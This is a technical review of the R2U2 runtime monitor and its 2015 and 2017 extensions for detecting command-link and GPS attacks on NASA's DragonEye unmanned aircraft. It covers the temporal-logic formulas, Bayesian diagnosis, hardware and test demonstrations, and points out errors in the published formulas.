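# Detecting attacks on unmanned aircraft in flight: the R2U2 security work of Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier

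## Why an unmanned aircraft needs a monitor that looks for attacks

R2U2 is a monitor that checks an unmanned aircraft's data against formal rules during flight. Its designers first built it to find failing components. In *R2U2* (2015), Johann Schumann, Patrick Moosbrugger and Kristin Yvonne Rozier extended it to recognise attacks. They presented the work that September at the International Conference on Runtime Verification in Vienna. Schumann and Moosbrugger were then with the company SGT at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Rozier was at the University of Cincinnati. *R2U2* (2017), a longer version by Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann, appeared in the journal *Formal Methods in System Design* with changed formulas and added results.

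A failure such as a broken sensor often shows up in the sensor's own readings, but an attack may appear as a legal command followed some minutes later by a strange motion of the aircraft. Neither event is strong evidence of an attack by itself, so the monitor has to connect events across time and across different parts of the aircraft.

### The aircraft and its openings

The test aircraft is NASA's DragonEye, which has a wingspan of 1.1 metres. Its on-board computer runs the flight software, which moves the control surfaces in response to commands and sensor readings. The sensors supply air pressure, airspeed, GPS position, compass heading and, from an inertial measurement unit, acceleration and rotation. The software uses these readings and a flight plan to calculate new settings for the elevator, rudder, ailerons and throttle. The sensors then measure the aircraft's changed motion, and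 the software repeats the calculation.

The operator uses a ground control station, a computer that sends commands and flight plans to the aircraft by radio and receives flight data from it. The papers use the term unmanned aerial system (UAS), which includes this ground equipment. Moosbrugger and colleagues add that the radio link is slow and unreliable, and that a fully autonomous mission has no link.

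Because the whole system is a feedback loop, a wrong position or a bad control setting leads to a movement of the rudder or elevator, which then shows up in the sensor data. A monitor can therefore look for attacks both in the inputs and in how the aircraft behaves afterwards.

DragonEye runs APM:Plane, an open-source program that by default has no security features and does not encrypt the link to the ground. Schumann and colleagues chose it because its structure closely resembles that of larger aircraft, and because open code let them study how an attack leads to a particular behaviour. They also wrote that their results carry over to highly secure flight software, but they did no experiments on such software, and the matching passage of the 2017 version omits that claim.

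Small research aircraft were exposed in 2015, and so were military and more expensive research aircraft. Military aircraft often sent live video without encryption, so people on the ground could watch it with cheap equipment. Operators controlled research aircraft worth millions of dollars over open radio links, trusting that an intruder "would have to know the frequencies". Iran had allegedly captured a CIA drone in 2011 by jamming its command link and sending it false GPS signals.

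Schumann and colleagues attribute much of this to weak flight computers, which could not encrypt large volumes of data such as camera pictures. Much of the technology also came from hobby radio control, where few people worried about security, and the rules of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had given security only a minor place. Weak computers explain unencrypted video better than unencrypted command links, since a command is a short message.

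### The case for watching in flight

Engineers can remove many vulnerabilities before takeoff by testing the software or proving that it has certain properties, but they cannot remove all of them. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in a tool overview also titled *R2U2*, point out that in complex systems that join software to physical machinery, some subsystems cannot be exhaustively verified. Some of the checking therefore has to continue while the system runs. An attack will also most likely come when the aircraft is already in the air.

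Secure software does not remove the need for a monitor, because it can process a false signal exactly as its designers intended and still fly the aircraft to the wrong place. The 2017 version discusses HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that had considerable success in building flight software that blocks insecure interactions by design. Moosbrugger and colleagues argue that even an aircraft with such software must sense its surroundings and interact with them.

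The case for a monitor is strongest for GPS, because civil GPS signals are not encrypted and an aircraft that needs its position has to get it from somewhere. The case is weaker for the command link, where good encryption and authentication would block many false commands. For that link, Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier rely more on what was actually in use. They write that even large commercial and military aircraft had either no encryption on the command link or encryption that an attacker could easily break. A monitor is therefore needed because prevention is incomplete, and it was very incomplete in 2015.

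Schumann and colleagues consider a fairly narrow range of attacks. They assume that every attack arrives by radio during flight, from a ground control station, from what appear to be GPS satellites, or from some other transmitter. They do not model compromised flight software, and they place interference with the compass, for example by a strong magnetic field, outside R2U2's scope. They list catching an aircraft in a net as a possible attack but do not try to detect it. R2U2 diagnoses attacks but does not prevent them or limit their damage, so the operator or some other system has to act on the diagnosis.

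Compromised flight software is the most important of these exclusions because, in the experiments, R2U2 gets its sensor and actuator values from the flight software. An attacker who controlled it could feed the monitor a record of a normal flight.

### Rules about time

Runtime verification means checking a system against formally stated rules while it runs. A proof made before flight covers every behaviour of a model of the aircraft, while a runtime check covers only the current flight, but with the real weather and the signals the aircraft actually receives.

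Most useful rules for aircraft involve time. Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (2013), give this one, with numbers meant only as an illustration: after a takeoff command, the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, it becomes

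□(command = takeoff → ◇[0,40 s] altitude ≥ 600 ft)

The box means "always", the diamond means "eventually", and the arrow means "if … then". The brackets hold the time limits, counted from the moment the monitor evaluates the statement. R2U2 counts in time steps, each of which is one sample of the flight data. In the security experiments, a sample comes every 200 milliseconds.

A short imaginary climb shows how the operators work. In this example, *p* means "the aircraft is climbing" and *q* means "the aircraft is at its assigned altitude".

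| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*: climbing | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| *q*: at assigned altitude | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

"Always *p* between 2 and 6", written □[2,6] *p*, is true at step 0 because the aircraft climbs at every step from 2 to 6. It is false at step 1 because the window now covers steps 3 to 7, and at step 7 the aircraft has levelled off.

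"Eventually *p* between 0 and 7", written ◇[0,7] *p*, is true if there is at least one climbing step in its window. It is true at step 0, and the data up to step 2 are enough to show this. With the shorter window in ◇[0,1] *p*, it would be false at step 0.

The formula *p* U[0,5] *q*, read "*p* until *q*, between 0 and 5", requires *q* to become true within the window and *p* to hold at every step before then. Here *p* means that the aircraft is climbing, and *q* means that it is at its altitude. The formula is true at step 2, because the aircraft climbs from step 2 through step 6 and reaches its altitude at step 7, exactly five steps later. With a limit of four steps, it would be false at step 2. It is false at step 0 with either limit, because the aircraft is neither climbing nor at its altitude then. An aircraft that kept climbing and never reached its altitude would also violate the formula.

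Metric temporal logic is temporal logic with explicit time limits. R2U2 also accepts formulas without explicit limits and uses the start and end of the mission as their bounds. An observer is the part of R2U2 that evaluates one formula on the incoming data.

### From broken rules to likely causes

An observer can establish whether a rule holds, but not why. If one altimeter indicates a climb and another a descent, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which. To estimate the cause, R2U2 uses a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities. Some variables, such as an instrument's reading, are observable, while others, such as the instrument's health, are hidden. An arrow from health to reading means that health influences the reading, and a table gives the probability of each reading for a healthy and for a faulty instrument. From these probabilities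 and the actual readings, R2U2 calculates how likely each instrument is to be healthy.

In 2013 Schumann and colleagues worked through an example with a barometric altimeter, which measures height from air pressure, and a laser altimeter, which measures distance to the ground. Before any reading arrives, their network assigns the barometric altimeter a 0.9 probability of being healthy and the less reliable laser altimeter 0.7. In this model, a healthy altimeter always reports the right direction, and a faulty one is right half the time. The inertial sensors provide a third, noisier indication.

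If the barometric altimeter and the inertial sensors indicate a climb while the laser indicates a descent, the tables give a probability of about 0.03 that the laser is healthy, down from 0.7, while the probability for the barometric altimeter stays at about 0.91. This diagnosis depends on both the agreement of two sources and the designers' prior beliefs about each instrument, so poor starting figures will produce poor diagnoses. For security work, the designers can add an attack to the network as another possible cause.

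### R2U2 before the security work

The altimeter network came out of a project on aircraft health. In 2013 Schumann and colleagues applied their framework to flight data from the Swift, an all-electric NASA aircraft with a 13-metre wingspan. Some of their rules set limits on single values, such as the maximum safe rate of descent. Others checked instruments against each other. For example, if the vertical speed is positive, the measured altitude should rise within two seconds. They also included flight rules like the one for takeoff. The Bayesian network identified a temporary outage of the laser altimeter. The team did all this on the ground, replaying recorded data as if the flight were under way.

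In *Temporal-Logic Based Runtime Observer Pairs for System Health Management of Real-Time Systems* (2014), Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann then gave the observers their formal basis, including a proof that their hardware encoding is correct. Further work in 2014 combined observers and Bayesian networks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

The 2013 paper already included a simulated software fault, although in 2015 Schumann and colleagues described this earlier work as health management for "hardware-only components" and the security version as the first implementation of R2U2 to include software. In the simulation, a nearly full file system slowed the messages between the aircraft's programs until the control loop lagged and the aircraft began to pitch up and down. A little after 100 seconds into the run, the network lowered the software's probability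 of health while keeping that of the sensors and actuators high. The fault was an unintended design flaw rather than an attack, but tracing an aircraft's oscillation back to a hidden cause in its software is close to the reasoning the security work needed.

The name R2U2 stands for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit", after requirements that Schumann and colleagues set out in 2013.

*Unobtrusive* means that the monitor must not change how the aircraft functions, upset the timing of its software, or use up its margins of size, weight, power or radio bandwidth. It must also not require recertifying the flight software. This last condition rules out the common technique of inserting reporting code into the monitored program. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier note in *Runtime Analysis with R2U2* (2016) that any alteration to safety-critical software can jeopardize an aircraft's flight certification.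 This is why the monitor runs on a separate chip.

*Responsive* means that the monitor works continuously and detects a change in a rule's status within a short delay that the designers know in advance.

To be *realizable* in practice, the monitor must connect to the aircraft's existing interfaces without writing to them. Test engineers must also be able to use it without deep knowledge of hardware design and change its rules without a long rebuild of the circuits.

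### How it differs from earlier monitors

Schumann and colleagues used these requirements to distinguish R2U2 from the only two earlier hardware monitors they knew of for formal properties of embedded systems. P2V, from Microsoft Research, turns assertions into monitoring circuits, but a programmer must first insert those assertions into the target program, which breaks the rule against modifying the flight software.

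BusMOP comes much closer, since it also runs on an FPGA and reads the traffic between components without slowing them down. The objections to it are that it reports only failures, handles only rules about the past, and runs code of the user's choosing whenever a rule fails. Reporting only failures is a real limitation. If a rule requires an event between steps 3 and 2005 and the event occurs at step 5, a monitor that reports only failures never produces any output about the rule. R2U2 reports success at step 5, and the Bayesian network can use that result at once. Rules about the future also suit aviation, where many requirements have the form "after this command, that must happen within so many seconds".

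Moosbrugger and colleagues later discuss several FPGA monitors beyond those two, including one that Heffernan and colleagues had published in 2014, before the Vienna conference. It watches a processor's memory traffic without extra code in the program, but it shares a chip with the system it monitors and handles only past-time rules. R2U2 therefore differs from the other monitors in combining rules about the future, a separate chip, and probabilistic diagnosis on top of the rules.

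The intrusion detectors TeStID, ORCHIDS and MONID already used temporal logic to describe attack patterns, but they were built for IT systems and infrastructure, which do not produce flight data such as an aircraft's pitch. In 2012, Javaid and colleagues simulated attacks on unmanned aircraft, most of which ended in a crash. They were looking for weak points and did not try to detect attacks in progress.

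The design closest in purpose to R2U2 is one that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2012, and Schumann and colleagues loosely follow their classification of attacks. Kim's group proposed more encryption and authentication, together with a "supervisor" that would detect abnormal activity in the autopilot. Moosbrugger and colleagues object that this remained a theoretical architecture and that it depends on an attack changing the aircraft's behaviour enough for the supervisor to detect. R2U2 partly shares that dependence, because its designers also assume that any successful attack will lead to some unusual and undesired behaviour. However, R2U2 also monitors the incoming commands and GPS signals for a matching trigger.

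## How R2U2 turns flight data into a probability of attack

R2U2 treats an attack as likely when a suspicious input arrives and matching post-attack behaviour follows within a set time. Post-attack behaviour means unusual motion, sensor readings or software activity after a successful attack. For example, the aircraft might oscillate strongly soon after an unusual command, although Schumann and colleagues note that an irresponsible pilot could cause the same sequence.

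Both the 2015 and the 2017 paper use four input patterns and four behaviour patterns. Each of them can also have an innocent cause.

| | Pattern | Example | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Badly formed or illegal commands | Many unreadable messages in a short time | Transmission errors |
| Input | Dangerous commands | A restart of the flight software in the air | For some of these commands, a real need during flight |
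| Input | Nonsensical or repeated navigation commands | The same waypoint (a position on the flight plan) over and over | A clumsy change of route |
| Input | Sudden changes in GPS signals | A jump in signal strength or in the number of satellites | Poor reception |
| Behaviour | Oscillation | Pitching up and down | Turbulence |
| Behaviour | Deviation from the flight path | A sudden turn, climb or descent | An unplanned but harmless manoeuvre |
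| Behaviour | Odd sensor readings | A jump, or a steady drift in one direction | A failing sensor |
| Behaviour | Unusual software activity | A memory leak or an illegal numerical value | A programming error |

Schumann and colleagues expect the list of inputs to stay incomplete, because attackers keep finding new methods. They also write that input patterns alone cannot reliably identify an attack. But waiting for matching behaviour works badly for the restart command, which they say will almost certainly crash an aircraft in flight and in all likelihood indicates an attack. A monitor that waited would not identify the attack until the aircraft was already crashing.

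### From signals to true and false

Temporal logic works on true and false values, but sensors produce noisy numbers. R2U2's signal processing unit therefore filters the signals and compares the results with thresholds.

One of the filters is a moving average. Suppose a rule checks whether the airspeed is above 30 metres per second, and five successive readings are 20, 21, 35, 20 and 20. Their average is 23.2, so the single odd reading does not make the condition true. The filter also delays detection of real changes. If the airspeed jumps from 20 to 35 and stays there, the average of the last five readings passes 30 only at the fourth high reading, 600 milliseconds after the first.

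R2U2 detects oscillations with a Fast Fourier Transform, which calculates how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. If the aircraft pitches up and down in a steady rhythm, the transform gives a large value at that frequency. R2U2 treats the statement "the aircraft is oscillating" as true when this value passes a threshold. At five samples a second, the transform can represent only frequencies up to 2.5 cycles per second. A faster vibration looks like a slower one, so R2U2 could not identify it correctly. Schumann and colleagues count fast vibration among the dangers because it can damage the aircraft or make its cameras useless.

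R2U2 also combines commands into groups, and a group is true whenever any of its members arrives. The "dangerous" group includes restarting the software, calibrating a sensor and disarming the aircraft. A second group holds commands that are unusual in the air, such as requests for the aircraft's parameters or waypoints. The third covers events that are suspicious when they keep recurring: navigation orders, changes of flight mode and invalid packets. With these groups a designer can cover many commands in one rule:

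□(command = takeoff → (¬dangerous command U landing complete))

The sign ¬ means "not". After takeoff, no dangerous command may arrive until the landing is complete. Since "until" also requires the landing to happen, an aircraft that never lands violates the rule even if it receives no dangerous command.

### Two observers for each rule

R2U2 runs two observers for every formula about the future. The asynchronous observer gives a final verdict as early as the data allow, along with the time step it applies to. The synchronous observer reports "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step.

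The imaginary climb from the previous section shows the difference. The aircraft climbs from step 2 to step 6 and has levelled off at step 7. The rule is □[2,6] *p*, which means "always climbing from step 2 to step 6".

For step 0, the last reading that matters arrives at step 6. The asynchronous observer then outputs (true, 0), meaning the rule is true for step 0. At step 7 the aircraft is no longer climbing. That reading falls within the windows for steps 1 to 5, so the observer can mark the rule false for all five at once. As Rozier and Schumann explain in their tool overview, R2U2 merges neighbouring verdicts that agree and keeps only the last, so the five results become (false, 5).

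The synchronous observer gives an output while the first verdict is still pending. For step 0 it should report "maybe" until step 6 and then "true". Moosbrugger and colleagues work through the same formula in their 2017 paper but give "false" at step 1. That looks like a mistake, because the window does not open until step 2 and the rule can still turn out true.

The synchronous observer outputs a value at every step, which some other on-board systems need and which also shows that the monitor is still running. Formulas about the past need only one observer because all their data have already arrived.

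### Linking the command to the movement

To connect a trigger with its effect, Schumann and colleagues gave this example in 2015:

□(parameter change ∧ ◇[100,200] oscillation)

The sign ∧ means "and". The parameters are control-loop settings. Each step lasts 200 milliseconds, so the window runs from 20 to 40 seconds after the change.

Read literally, the formula requires a parameter change at every step of the flight, because the box applies to everything in the brackets. A realistic attack would not look like this. Suppose an attacker changes one parameter at step 1000 and the aircraft is oscillating at step 1150. The part in brackets is true at step 1000 but false at step 1001, when no parameter change arrives, so the whole formula is false.

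Moosbrugger and colleagues dropped the "always" from this example in 2017:

parameter change ∧ ◇[100,200] oscillation

R2U2 evaluates a formula again at each step, so the formula doesn't need an "always" to be checked continuously. The new version is true for step 1000, and the asynchronous observer can report this at step 1150. Schumann and colleagues probably meant the box, the symbol for "always", as an instruction to check continuously. The 2017 formulas for harmful settings still begin with one.

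With a 200-step window, the formula misses an oscillation that starts 201 steps after a parameter change, but a wider window would link more commands to turbulence that happened to follow them. Ruling out a command also takes longer than flagging one. If no oscillation follows a parameter change, the observer cannot output "false" for that step until all 200 steps, or 40 seconds, have passed.

### Weighing the verdicts

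A formula of this kind can be true without an attack, so R2U2 passes the observers' verdicts to a Bayesian network. Moosbrugger and colleagues describe a general structure in which sensor nodes hold these verdicts or other discrete readings, and command nodes hold inputs that the network treats as certain. Hidden nodes represent the health of each component and can also represent the state of the aircraft, such as whether it is climbing. At each step, R2U2 recalculates the probabilities of the health nodes and, in a security network, of an attack.

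Both papers use a sudden change in measured altitude as an example. The cause could be a fault in the barometric altimeter, laser altimeter or GPS receiver, or it could be GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals make the receiver compute a wrong position. Spoofing becomes more likely if the two altimeters agree while the GPS signal strength jumps, whereas strong disagreement between the altimeters makes a sensor failure more likely.

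The papers give no probabilities for this example, so the ones used here are invented to illustrate the calculation. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four causes is present and that, for any given cause, the two pieces of evidence are independent.

| Cause | Probability before the evidence | Chance that the altimeters agree | Chance of a jump in GPS signal strength | Probability after both |
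|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser altimeter fault | 60% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Barometric altimeter fault | 20% | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| GPS receiver fault | 15% | 90% | 20% | 38% |
| GPS spoofing | 5% | 90% | 80% | 51% |

Each row's probability is the product of its first three numbers divided by the sum of the four products. The probability of spoofing rises from 5% to 51%. If the altimeters had disagreed and the signal had stayed steady, it would have fallen to about 0.2%, and a laser fault would have been the most likely explanation, at 74%.

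Schumann and colleagues note that designers can also make the network account for GPS signals jumping more often where reception is weak. If the chance of a jump without spoofing is 50% in such an area, the probability of spoofing given the same evidence is only 25%. The figures in the networks for the 2017 experiments were mainly "educated guesses".

The altimeter example is also simpler than a real flight. Only the laser altimeter measures distance to the ground, so the two altimeters can disagree over hills even when both work correctly. The flight software on the test aircraft takes altitude from the barometer and uses GPS only for latitude and longitude, so a false GPS altitude would not by itself make the aircraft climb or descend.

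Moosbrugger and colleagues chose a static Bayesian network over a dynamic one, which can reason about time directly, because the observers already handle timing efficiently. To represent the parameter-change rule, a dynamic network would have to carry information about the command through up to 200 steps, whereas an observer reduces that history to one value.

A static network also makes the calculation time predictable. Before the flight, R2U2's tools convert the network into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. During flight, R2U2 goes through the circuit once upwards and once downwards, then does a division.

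The drawback is that the network has no memory of its own, so once an event has left every observer's window, it no longer affects the probability, even if it was strong evidence of an attack a moment earlier.

### The hardware

Schumann and colleagues ran the 2015 monitor on a Parallella board, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. The board has an ordinary processor and an FPGA, the type of configurable chip on which R2U2 runs. Their design took 128 input signals. It used 40% of the chip's registers, which store bits, and 64% of its lookup tables, small memories that act as logic circuits. The design's maximum clock frequency was about 85 MHz.

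These figures do not depend on the number or length of the formulas, because R2U2 loads the formulas into fixed circuits as short binary programs.

At 85 MHz the chip has about 17 million clock cycles for each sample of flight data, so speed was hardly a constraint. Moosbrugger and colleagues calculated in 2017 that their serial link could carry 2,090 bytes per sample, enough for 16,720 true/false signals. On the larger chip they used, the threshold checks took up most of the space. Moving those checks from hardware into software cut the design's share of the lookup tables from about 85% to 19%.

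Only part of R2U2 ran in the FPGA during the experiments. In 2015 the Linux system on the same board prepared the signals and evaluated the Bayesian network, and in 2017 Moosbrugger and colleagues again did both in software. The hardware results therefore apply mainly to the temporal logic observers.

### How isolated is the monitor?

Schumann and colleagues claim that R2U2 is "highly resilient to attacks" because it is separate hardware. They list among the contributions of the 2015 work that attackers cannot reprogram the monitor in flight. In the intended design, R2U2 taps the wires between the aircraft's components and only reads the signals. Moosbrugger and colleagues suggest using an opto-isolator, which passes a signal as light so that the two circuits have no electrical connection. An attacker who took over the flight computer would then have no obvious route into the monitor.

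In the experiments, however, the flight software supplied the data. According to the 2017 account, a task added to that software collected the data and sent them to R2U2 over a serial link. The task ran at the lowest priority so that it would not disturb the control of the aircraft. Adding it changed the flight software, which the requirement of unobtrusiveness was supposed to rule out.

The separate chip protected R2U2's calculations much better than its incoming data. Each transmission carried a checksum, which catches accidental errors but doesn't protect against compromised flight software, because that software could calculate a correct checksum for false data. R2U2 can detect when transmissions stop or arrive late, and from this it can detect a restart of the flight software. It cannot determine why the data are late, and an attack that overloads the flight computer would interrupt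 the lowest-priority task first.

An attacker could target the monitor itself. If R2U2 can only read data, an attacker who subverted it could produce false alarms or suppress real ones but could not move the rudder. Rozier and Schumann report that R2U2 had to be read-only on NASA's Swift aircraft but could publish messages to other programs in NASA's Autonomy Operating System. Publishing messages increases the danger, because a false alarm could change the flight if those programs act on R2U2's diagnoses.

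Later development has also weakened the 2015 argument about reprogramming. Version 3.0, from 2023, lets users swap rule sets while the monitored system is running, for example when a mission enters a new phase or a spacecraft's hardware ages. In *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026) also call changeable rules desirable for complex safety-critical systems, and they designed a chip around them. But anyone who can load a new rule set can remove the rule that would have exposed an attack. An aircraft that uses this feature therefore needs strong protection for its updates, which a monitor with fixed rules could do without.

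### R2U2 since 2017

In 2015 Schumann and colleagues said they were releasing their extension so that others could reproduce the work. Two years later Rozier and Schumann wrote that R2U2 was a research prototype with no freely available version. R2U2 is now open source. Version 3.0 added a more readable language for rules and a tool that estimates how much memory and time those rules need.

R2U2's developers report a wide range of users. The team responsible for the Vehicle System Manager of NASA's planned Lunar Gateway station chose R2U2 to check that system in operation. R2U2 is also on the chip that controls the knee of NASA's Robonaut2 robot, and Japan's space agency used it on a satellite mission with only 200 kilobytes of memory for the monitor. In a traffic management system for unmanned aircraft, it found a timing fault in a flight plan. These are health and safety applications, so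 they are better evidence that R2U2 can check rules than that it can detect attacks.

*R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) also lists the DragonEye among the aircraft that have carried R2U2, citing the 2015 security paper. Most of the experiments in that paper ran on the aircraft's flight computer in a laboratory.

A new version of R2U2, written in the programming language Rust, bears more directly on security. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier explain in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* that the C version is open to memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. Attackers often exploit such errors, which safe Rust prevents.

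While writing correctness proofs for the new version, Aurandt and colleagues found several errors in the earlier implementation. One error made a queue with room for a single result always appear empty. The algorithms containing it date from 2020, so it could not have affected the 2015 and 2017 experiments. They then used a verification tool to check the Rust code of 25 operators, but the tool could not handle all of R2U2, and the check did not cover the compiler that translates the rules.

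The playground is a web page that runs the Rust version. A user enters a rule and a series of inputs, steps through the inputs and watches the verdicts appear on a timeline. A user who entered the 2015 parameter-change formula would soon see the problem with its "always".

The current R2U2 no longer seems to include Bayesian diagnosis. The *Execution Engines* page in the C version's documentation lists only two working engines. One evaluates temporal logic, and the other, the Booleanizer, turns numbers and other data into true or false values. The corresponding Rust page lists the same two, and the R2U2 project page describes the output as a stream of true and false verdicts. Researchers have since connected R2U2 to a separate Bayesian network to diagnose faults in an unmanned aircraft's electric powertrain. Anyone rebuilding the attack diagnosis with the current version would also have to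 supply the network.

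## How the monitor detects attacks through the command link

Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier tested R2U2 on three attacks in much the same way. Two, harmful control settings and a takeover of the command link, reach the aircraft as radio commands. The third is GPS spoofing.

### The test set-up

Schumann and colleagues list case studies "on a real NASA DragonEye" among their contributions, but they ran most of the 2015 experiments on Ironbird, a laboratory set-up with the aircraft's original flight computer hardware. Moosbrugger and colleagues report that they ran most of the experiments for the 2017 version either on Ironbird or entirely in software. Neither version describes an attack on a DragonEye in flight.

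In the software tests, the flight software ran on a desktop computer, while the open-source program JSBSim simulated the aircraft's motion. Two ground control stations, one for the operator and one for the attacker, sent commands in MAVLink, the aircraft's message format.

Simulation is a reasonable way to test whether the monitor detects false commands, because the flight software handles a false command the same way in simulation as in flight. It is less convincing for testing whether the monitor detects oscillations in the aircraft's movement, since real gusts and sensor noise could hide an oscillation or look like one.

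Moosbrugger and colleagues set the thresholds and time limits by hand from the logs of their test flights. They designed several flights for each attack. They also flew scenarios meant to provoke false warnings, in which random or environmental causes produced behaviour similar to that seen in an attack. They then refined the rules and the probabilities, which were largely guesses, mainly by trial and error.

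The 2017 version presents one demonstration flight for each attack and does not report rates of false alarms or missed attacks. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier planned benchmarks to measure both. The results show that R2U2 can recognise an attack its designers prepared it for, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it would be wrong.

### Harmful control settings

On 14 September 2000, the operator of a Predator, a US military surveillance aircraft, accidentally erased part of its memory during a flight near Indian Springs, Nevada. Schumann and colleagues write that the command wiped the flight software's parameters and radio frequencies. According to Nextgov's *Memory loss causes UAV crash* (2001), the crew tried to restore the link, but the aircraft soon stalled and crashed several minutes later. Schumann and colleagues put the cost of the crash at $3.7 million.

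No attacker was involved, but the accident shows how much damage one valid command can do. MAVLink also lets a ground control station change the settings of the aircraft's control loops. Operators need this function to adapt the software to a particular aircraft, but an attacker could use it to make the aircraft unstable.

The first demonstration used such a setting, the pitch gain, which determines how strongly the software corrects the angle of the nose. If the gain is far too high, the software responds to a slightly low nose with too much elevator. The nose then rises too far, and the software overcorrects in the other direction.

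At about step 2800, a little over nine minutes into the recording, a malicious command set the gain extremely high. The aircraft began a strong, slow pitching motion, which subsided only after the gain was reset at about step 5100, more than seven minutes later. At step 5900, a harmful damping setting caused a smaller, faster oscillation that built up much sooner.

Schumann and colleagues used this formula for the slow oscillation in 2015:

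□(parameter change ∧ ◇[0,1200] □[0,300] oscillation)

At five steps a second, the oscillation must begin within 1200 steps (four minutes) of the parameter change and then continue for 300 steps (one minute). For the fast oscillation, the limits are 500 steps (100 seconds) and 200 steps (40 seconds). The team chose a shorter delay limit here to reduce false alarms, since this oscillation starts almost immediately.

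R2U2 cannot confirm the slow pattern until the oscillation has lasted a minute. If the oscillation starts late, confirmation can come as much as five minutes after the command. A single sample below the oscillation threshold also restarts the minute. The one-minute requirement filters out short disturbances, but Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier warn that oscillations can break an aircraft apart. A badly unstable aircraft may be lost before R2U2 confirms the pattern.

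Moosbrugger and colleagues changed the formula in 2017:

□(◇[0,2000] parameter change ∧ ◇[0,2000] □[0,300] oscillation)

The longer limit, 2000 steps, is six minutes and 40 seconds. The new formula also no longer requires the events to occur in a particular order, because each "eventually" can be satisfied by its own event anywhere in the same window. Suppose turbulence shakes the aircraft for more than a minute, and five minutes after it began the operator changes a setting to steady the flight. The part in brackets is true when the oscillation begins, even though the parameter change came later, in response to the oscillation.

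The accompanying text still requires the oscillation to follow the command, so the change looks like an error. Both formulas also keep the outer "always", which causes the same problem as in the simpler parameter-change rule. Without it, the 2015 formula would match the text, and the designer could then choose any time limit.

The alarms in this demonstration came directly from the formulas. Neither version describes a Bayesian network for weighing other explanations, such as turbulence. The formulas also cannot distinguish an attacker from an operator who chose a bad setting. This distinction matters little for saving the aircraft, since the setting needs correcting in either case, but it matters for diagnosing an attack.

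The oscillation rule would probably have missed the Predator accident, because the aircraft stalled and the accounts mention no oscillation. A rule against dangerous commands between takeoff and landing could have flagged the command at once. But the link was gone, so only a system on board could have acted on the warning.

### Takeover of the command link

In the second demonstration, an attacker used another ground control station to take over the aircraft. The attacker's first attempts to connect produced many bad packets, as can happen when the channel or protocol version is wrong. They then requested information such as the aircraft's parameters and waypoints. Finally, they flooded the link with orders to fly to a new destination and changed the aircraft's home position to the same place.

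The flood immediately overwrote the operator's attempts to correct the course. An order to return home would also have sent the aircraft to the attacker's destination. Schumann and colleagues found no simple way for the operator to prevent the takeover except by deliberately crashing the aircraft. They add that operators sometimes protect an aircraft from jamming by making it ignore all further commands, but this could also stop them from recovering it during such an attack.

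The 2015 version gives four formulas for detecting the attack, and three of them do not match their English explanations. In the table, ∨ means "or".

| | 2015 formula | Explanation in the text | What makes the formula true |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | □[0,10](bad packets = 0 ∨ (bad packets ≥ 1 U[0,10] bad packets = 0)) | No more than one bad packet in any 10 steps | Every run of bad steps ends within 10 steps |
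| F2 | □(takeoff → (¬unusual command U landing complete)) | No unusual command between takeoff and landing | The same, provided that the aircraft lands |
| F3 | □[0,30] navigation command | No continuous navigation commands for more than 30 steps | A navigation command at every step from 0 to 30 |
| F4 | □[0,60] unusual command | No continuous recurring commands for more than 60 steps | An unusual command at every step from 0 to 60 |

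F1 is much too permissive. Suppose bad packets arrive only at steps 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A clean step follows each bad one, so the formula is true, although the explanation allows only one bad packet. The formula also doesn't count the bad packets within a step. It becomes false only when bad packets arrive at 11 steps in a row, which takes about two seconds.

F3 means the opposite of its explanation. It is true during a flood of navigation commands and false during a normal flight, whereas F1 and F2 are true when nothing is wrong. F4 is reversed in the same way. A Bayesian network can handle this only if its tables treat "true" as a sign of trouble for F3 and F4 and as a sign of normal operation for F1 and F2. Schumann and colleagues did not publish the tables in 2015, so a reader cannot check whether they do.

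F3 and F4 would also miss a flood that paused once every few seconds. Moosbrugger and colleagues fixed both problems in 2017 by averaging the counts and comparing them with limits. All four new formulas are true when the traffic looks normal.

| 2017 formula | What it counts | Averaging period | Normal value per step | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Bad packets | 10 steps (2 s) | Below 1.5 | 500 steps (100 s) |
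| F2 | Commands that are unusual in the air | None | 0 | 300 steps (60 s) |
| F3 | Navigation commands | 20 steps (4 s) | At most 10 | 300 steps (60 s) |
| F4 | Suspiciously recurring commands | 40 steps (8 s) | At most 0.3 | 300 steps (60 s) |

F4's limit is much stricter than F3's. If the figures are averages, as the text describes them, F3 allows 50 navigation commands a second and F4 allows 1.5 recurring commands a second. The text gives F4's limit as 10, but the definition sets it at 0.3.

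The text also says the windows cover the last 300 or 500 steps, although the formulas look forward. The difference is small in practice. After the last excess of bad packets, R2U2 needs 500 clean steps before it can report that F1 is true again.

### How the probability of attack changed

Moosbrugger and colleagues fed the four results into a Bayesian network that estimated whether an attack was under way and whether the radio link was healthy. A fifth input, the link's signal strength, stayed at "OK" throughout because the simulation did not include it.

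| Time step | Time | Change in the evidence | Probability of attack | Probability that the link is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0:00 | All four formulas true | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 550 | 1:50 | Many bad packets (F1 false) | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 980 | 3:16 | Many recurring commands (F4 false) | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 1060 | 3:32 | Unusual commands (F2 false) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
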